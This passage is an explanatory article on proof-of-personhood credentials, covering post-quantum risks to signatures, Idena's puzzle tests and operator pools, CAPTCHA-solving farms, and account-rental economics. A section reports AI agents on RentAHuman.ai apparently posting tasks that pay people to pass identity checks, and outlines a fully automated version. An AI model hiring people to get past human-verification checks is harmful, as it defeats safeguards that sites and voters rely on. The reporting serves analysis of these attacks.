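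Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are affected from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. In it, the NSA tells operators to look for certain elliptic-curve methods but still allows RSA as a stopgap. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from this that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already recommended the same alternatives, so the list might look like this without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

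A scheme like Porcelli's depends on three kinds of signature, and a forger would gain something different from each.

| Forged signature | What the forger could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's, on identity records | Invent residents and collect tokens for them from honest issuers | Checking each record with the state, which would then learn who collects tokens |
| The issuer's, on tokens | Make unlimited tokens for every site that accepts the issuer | A site receiving more tokens than the issuer signed |
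| The phone's, proving that it holds the record's key | Use a real person's record after seeing it once | Little, while wallets allow several pseudonyms |

The privacy of the tokens makes forgery harder to notice, because the issuer never sees the tokens it signs and so cannot check a suspicious one against a list. It knows only how many it signed. If it gives a million people 210 tokens each per week, it signs 210 million. A site that normally receives 5 million a week could then accept another 200 million forged ones without the total exceeding the number signed, though the extra traffic would presumably attract attention sooner.

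Frequent key changes help if an attack is slow. If breaking one key takes a month of computing, a token key that lasts a week expires before the attacker finishes, but a key that a state uses for years to sign identity records is still in use. If breaking a key takes an hour, changing it weekly helps very little. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have informed knows which case applies. US agencies said the findings are not an "immediate and widespread threat", which Valsorda reads as a possible sign that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford it.

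Wallet credentials typically carry elliptic-curve signatures, while Porcelli's tokens use RSA. If Valsorda is right, the identity record is less secure than the token. Secure tokens would not help much, because an issuer would be giving them to people who do not exist.

### Why past visits would stay private

A forger who broke blind RSA completely would still not learn which sites Marta had visited. In the example with N = 33, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, work out that d is 7, and forge the issuer's signatures. But they still cannot tell whether the 32 that the issuer signed was a disguised 4, a disguised 5 or one of the other 18 possibilities, since each fits equally well. The protection comes from the random blinding factor, not from the difficulty of a calculation, so neither a better algorithm nor a faster computer can undo it later.

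Encrypted connections lack this protection. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. If someone recorded Marta's connection to the news site and later broke its encryption, they would see her network address and the pages she read. Blind signatures would not prevent this, because they protect only the link between the refill and the visit.

### How far the replacements have come

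Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and four other companies backed a faster move to post-quantum algorithms in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Credentials and tokens depend on signatures. Valsorda describes post-quantum key exchange, which protects the contents of a connection, as widely available, but post-quantum signatures as much less so.

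Work on quantum-resistant identity cards is still at the research stage. The German company Giesecke+Devrient (G+D) is taking part in an EU project to build quantum-resistant protocols into the cards' chips, according to *G+D advances post-quantum identity cards through EU research project* (Jadhav, 2026). Wallets on phones should be easier to update, but the phone's security chip also has to support the new signature, so some owners may need a new phone. The delay in launching the wallets at least gives governments a chance to change the signatures before hundreds of services depend on them.

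Making tokens resistant to quantum computers takes more than replacing the signature algorithm. Blinding works in RSA because multiplying the message by 2³ multiplies the signature by 2. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, has no such property. The issuer could instead sign a sealed commitment to the random number. The browser would later reveal the number and prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signature on a commitment to it. This can work with post-quantum signatures, but the proof is far longer than an RSA signature and takes more computation to create and check.

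The replacement algorithms face the same kind of scrutiny. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. This could be bad news, since AI damaged an algorithm meant for the future, or a sign that the selection process works, since the flaw was found before anyone relied on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), took the second view. He thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking algorithms, because the world is already changing the ones it uses, unless AI undermines every hard problem that cryptographers rely on.

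That exception is the main limit on the independence of these credentials. Hurst explains that cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would mean solving a particular mathematical problem, but nobody knows for certain how hard that problem is. Personhood credentials need some such problem to be too hard for anyone to solve, and need governments and companies to replace a weak algorithm before attackers can exploit it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness, and a system that includes millions of plastic cards has little of that ability.

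### Exclusion, revocation and pressure to identify

The Clear Human Web shuts out anyone without a PID in a wallet, including people who live outside the EU and residents without a suitable phone. A news site that joined would lose its readers in Brazil, and an elderly reader in Riga who uses a library computer might be unable to enter. Ozols stresses that the Latvian wallet will be optional, but someone whose usual sites required it would not feel free to go without one.

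Accepting several kinds of issuer, as Adler and colleagues recommend, would let more people in. It would also raise the limit on tokens per person, which is the total a person can get from all accepted issuers. This is an acceptable tradeoff for a comment section, but it may not be for a binding vote.

A state that issues identities can also withdraw them. If Marta's government revoked her PID, perhaps because she had criticised it, her next refill would fail, and at the end of the epoch she would lose access to every site that required tokens. Porcelli replies that the tokens she already holds would keep working until then and that the state would not learn what she had been reading. A longer epoch would give her more time to appeal, but stolen tokens would also work for longer and an attacker would have more time to break the issuer's key. A second issuer independent of the state would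 help her more. The state can also find out who uses the system if it runs the issuer or obtains its records. Where issuers are national, each token also shows the visitor's country.

The broadest objection is that an easy proof of personhood would spread to sites that don't need one. Once most visitors can provide it with a click, a site that demands it loses few of them, and visitors without it start to look suspicious. Adler and colleagues fear a worse outcome if AI-run accounts overwhelm the internet and sites have nothing better, because sites may then ask for legal identities and keep a record of what each person does. Something like this is already happening with age checks. According to research that Porcelli cites, a single provider serves more than 60% of the complying sites in US states that require these checks, and it often asks for face photographs and government documents.

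Porcelli's design makes it easier for a site to ask for an anonymous token than for a name, because a site that only accepts tokens would not have to register and one that wants names would. The EU's age-verification scheme sets a precedent, since sites can check its anonymous proofs of age without registering. But registration mainly deters small sites, as a large shop or social network that wants names can handle the paperwork.

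Anonymity also leaves open whether people should need a government document to read a public web page. A site could leave its pages open and ask for proof only before a vote or a comment. But in Porcelli's scheme, voting and commenting, unlike reading, need a lasting pseudonym for each site, which the wallets cannot yet provide.

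## Idena and CAPTCHA farms: real people who pass the test for someone else

Even a test that tells people from machines perfectly can let a bot in if a real person passes it and hands the result to the bot's owner. Employers have advertised for people to do this since at least 2006, and the method requires no progress in AI.

### A dollar per thousand puzzles

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought CAPTCHA solutions from eight services and signed up as workers on two of the sites that supply them. A customer's program would copy a puzzle from, say, Google's sign-up page and send it to the service, which showed it to a worker and returned the answer. The median answer took 14 seconds, and seven of the eight services got 86% to 89% of the puzzles right.

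Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand solutions. Workers received between 50 cents and $1 per thousand, which comes to 15 to 30 cents an hour at one puzzle every 12 seconds. In 2007 employers had offered as much as $10 per thousand, but anyone with an internet connection can do the work, so it moved to wherever wages were lowest. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers submitted fake puzzles that asked for the current time. Of the answers that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched the time zone that includes China.

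New kinds of puzzle can defeat a trained program, but they barely slow these services down, because their workers only have to read the new instructions. Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to pick out the cats among photographs of cats and dogs, and less than six weeks later one service was selling solutions at double its usual price.

Prices have changed little since. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported 70 cents to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. More recently, for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-Hard?*, the researchers who built the Halligan solver joined 2Captcha, a solving service, as a worker and intercepted the data behind a task. It listed a rate of 0.001, which is $1 per thousand if the unit is dollars. The data also had fields for the customer's cookies and network connection, so that the worker and the bot would look like the same visitor to the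 website.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA works as a small tax on abuse. In their example, a spam message earns about a thousandth of a cent and opening an email account costs a tenth of a cent, so the spammer recovers the cost after about 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would not raise this tax above the cost of hiring people to solve it.

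### One test, at the same hour for everyone

The tax is low partly because one worker can pass the test 300 times an hour. Idena, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) launched in August 2019, tried to prevent this. It aimed to give every person one account, with one vote and an equal reward in Idena's own currency. Every one to three weeks, all participants start a test at the same announced time and have two minutes to solve six puzzles (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024, *Compressed to 0*).

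Each puzzle shows the same four pictures in two different orders, and the participant chooses the order that tells a story. In one example, the correct order is flour, mixing, frying, pancakes. Participants make the puzzles. CoinDesk described such common-sense tests as easy for humans but difficult for AI. Someone who wants two accounts has to solve twelve puzzles in the same two minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotes, that a few unusually quick people can manage two accounts and that three is very rare.

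Idena's design relies on machines being unable to solve the puzzles and on people being unable to take two tests at once. AI progress directly weakens only the puzzles, but once machines can solve them, holding all the tests in the same hour stops helping too, because a program can take a thousand tests at once.

*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on old Idena puzzles. People had solved 95.3% of them, and guessing would give about 50%. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 77.9%, even though it saw only short written descriptions of the pictures. Combining the answers of 15 models gave 85.2%. Models have since become much better at interpreting pictures, so a current one would presumably score higher.

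Even the 2024 result was worrying. An account that solves at least 75% of Idena's puzzles is "verified" and can vote. The higher status of "human" requires at least 92% over at least 24 puzzles, so someone with exactly 24 has to get at least 23 right. If each answer is independent, an average person would do this 69% of the time and the combined models 11% of the time. An attacker who entered the models under a thousand names could expect about 110 "human" accounts, although Idena admits newcomers only by invitation, which would slow the attack.

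The computer scientist Bryan Ford had already proposed a method without puzzles in 2008, the "pseudonym party", where people meet in person at an announced time. The organisers close the entrances, and everyone inside receives one anonymous token on the way out. If parties in many towns take place at the same hour, nobody can attend two. The organisers do not need to know anyone's name or scan anyone's eyes, and a better AI model does not help an attacker because each token requires a person to be physically present.

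The drawback is that people have to turn up. Ford points out that they already do so for concerts, protests and religious services, but anyone who is ill or working at the time would miss out. Dishonest organisers could also hand out extra tokens or report a party that never took place, and a buyer could wait outside and pay attendees for their tokens.

### Who held the keys

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create Idena accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. The problem was people who took the test for someone else.

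Idena's ledger is public, so anyone can see which account pays which. As the network grew, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to a single address at the same moment. The money then went to currency exchanges and never returned to the participants' accounts. The timing suggests that a program was making the payments, which it could do only with the accounts' secret keys. Later, people found modified copies of Idena's software that let participants solve the puzzles without seeing the key to their own account. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team of finding more than 500 people willing to take the test for pay.

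These hidden pools ran a separate server for each account, which made the accounts look independent. In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join a pool openly. An open pool needed only one server but had only one vote. The change made many pools visible but also cheaper to run. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever attracted more than 100 accounts. In every pool, accounts had joined or closed at the same time or one right after another. In nearly all of them, the operator had also collected rewards that accounts earned before joining, when the operator was presumably not yet providing any service. The researchers then used payments between pools to identify those with the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities. In May 2022 these 23 controlled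 at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts.

The ledger shows who could use the keys, but not what the participants knew or earned. Some may have been glad to let an operator handle the technical chores. Ohlhaver and colleagues believe most were "puppets", partly because they found no advertisements for such a service and no complaints from its customers. Better evidence comes from the operators. Two of them, in Russia and Indonesia, controlled about 14% of all accounts and said openly that they paid people to take the test. An Egyptian operator shared images of children taking part.

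The 40% figure is probably too low, because the researchers did not examine 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its currency, but this finding is unlikely to raise the currency's price.

Operators had plenty to gain, because the median reward was $14 per account and session for about a quarter of an hour's work. At Indonesia's median wage of 72 cents an hour, that time earns 18 cents. An operator could pay a participant ten times as much, $1.80, and keep $12.20, less server costs. Participants could have earned the $14 themselves, but only if they knew what the key was for, kept a computer running and found a way to exchange the currency.

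### What an account costs to rent

The same calculation applies to any test that a person can pass for someone else. Let V be what an attacker expects to gain from one account and R the cost of renting it. Renting is profitable as long as V is greater than R. A limit of one account per person cannot change V, but it raises R, because the attacker has to pay a different person for each account instead of paying the same person for a few more seconds.

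Suppose someone wants 1,000 fake votes in an online poll. If a puzzle is the only protection, the votes cost $1, and one worker can provide them in less than three and a half hours. If each person can vote only once, the attacker needs 1,000 people. Paying each person $2 and spending another $1 to find each one brings the total to $3,000. That is enough to protect a poll about the best pizza in town, but a company that values winning at $20,000 can rent the votes and still come out $17,000 ahead.

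The limit also makes a large attack harder to organise and hide. An attacker who needs 100,000 people will run out of those who accept $2, and one of the recruits may talk to a journalist. If the attacker can use the same 1,000 people in 30 polls, though, each poll costs only $100.

The rent for an account depends on what it is worth to its owner, which may be almost nothing. A person who never votes in online polls loses nothing by selling the right to do so. If a site accepts credentials from all over the world, attackers can also rent them in the poorest country where people hold them, at a price set by wages there, however rich the site's own users are.

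### Agents that hire people

Finding willing people used to take contacts or time. In February 2026, RentAHuman.ai opened to let AI agents hire people directly. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through interfaces meant for software. People can use those interfaces too, so this does not prove that an AI agent decided to post any of the tasks. But one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that a program posted them.

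Many of the tasks were harmless, such as designing software. Others amounted to passing a check for someone else.

| Task | Offer per worker |
|---|---|
| Follow a social-media account | $1 |
| Register with a cryptocurrency exchange, including its identity check | $3 to $5 |
| Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12 to $15 |
| Help with a one-time login code | $60 |
| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 |
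| Take another person's place in job interviews and team meetings | $60 an hour |

The median offer across all tasks, harmless ones included, was $25 per worker. These figures are advertised prices rather than actual payments. The tasks had room for 12,049 workers, but the people or programs that posted them had filled very few of those places. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The median task received 29 applications, so workers might well have accepted less.

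Even so, the offers show that some checks cost far more to pass than a puzzle. A Gmail account, at $12, costs 12,000 times as much as a CAPTCHA solution. Yet an exchange's identity check, which relies on a real person's details, was offered for as little as $3. The researchers describe a possible next step in which a program posts such tasks, chooses the workers and collects the login details by itself. The program's owner would never have to contact the people who pass the tests.

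### Lending a credential to one's own agent

A person might also let an AI agent use their credential on their behalf, for example to read the news or book a table. Porcelli considers this legitimate as long as the agent stays within the owner's quota. An agent that uses up the week's tokens leaves none for its owner. The site can also limit its load by capping the length and speed of each visit. With 20 one-hour sessions a week and ten pages a minute, for example, a person and their agents can together fetch at most 12,000 pages a week.

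Porcelli acknowledges that a site cannot tell a token lent to an agent from one rented to a stranger. The design therefore allows both and relies on limiting how many tokens each person gets. If each person could be only one visitor to a site, anyone who rented out their visit could not use the site themselves.

The opposing view is that many sites want a person's attention or judgement, and a quota guarantees neither. A dating site's members, for example, want to write to each other. If a million people let the same AI model write their comments on a proposed law, each would stay within the quota, but officials would mostly be reading opinions generated by one model. Ohlhaver and colleagues similarly argue that a pool of real people on Idena who all follow one operator's instructions behaves much like one person with many accounts.

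Delegation does not harm a ticket seller, who cares only how many tickets each person gets. But it defeats the purpose of collecting opinions or votes, even if every owner has agreed to it.

### Why renting is hard to deter

Idena tried to make accounts risky to buy by locking up 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the secret key could withdraw the stake, but doing so closed the account, so a buyer had to worry that the seller had kept a copy of the key and would take the money. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit this rule, among others, with discouraging one-off sales like those that have been a problem for World. Pool operators did not have this worry, because they often held the key from the beginning and paid people by the session.

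Participants also had to return for each test or gradually lose their status. This made accounts more expensive to keep, but an operator could replace a worker who left, because Idena did not check that the same person solved the puzzles each time. A repeated iris scan would prevent this, though the operator could still pay the original person to come back. In December 2020 Idena began adding watermarks to the puzzles to alert people who were working for a pool. Few of them seem to have reacted, and Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022.

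Cryptographers have tried to give buyers less reason to trust sellers. A voting system can withhold any receipt, so that voters cannot prove to a buyer how they voted. A seller could get round this by locking the signing key inside a protected part of a processor that will sign only votes for the buyer's candidate. A proposed defence, the "proof of complete knowledge", shows that whoever holds the key can use it freely. The seller could then always break the promise, so a sensible buyer would not pay. But the proof does not show that the holder is the rightful owner, so a pool operator who has the key can produce the proof too.

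Motoyama and colleagues noted that websites could in principle keep out cheap foreign labour by asking questions that workers from other cultures would struggle to answer. One of the solving services they tested made new customers type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic, which kept out many Westerners. A Danish forum could ask about Danish children's television, so that an attacker would have to pay Danish wages. Today a language model could answer most such questions.

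Most of these measures remain confined to blockchain projects and research papers because they burden honest users. Idena could take the stake out of the rewards it paid, but on an ordinary website users would have to deposit their own money. Regular in-person checks take time and travel. Searching for accounts that act together conflicts with privacy. Ohlhaver and colleagues could find the pools only because Idena's payments were public and the operators had little reason to hide them. World's proofs and Porcelli's tokens are designed to conceal links between accounts, so a pool that controlled 40% of the accounts on a site might leave no visible pattern.

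Paper elections limit vote-selling by making people vote alone in a booth, where a buyer cannot watch. A pseudonym party could add a booth and hold the vote on the spot. That would protect the vote, but not a token that people take home to use later.
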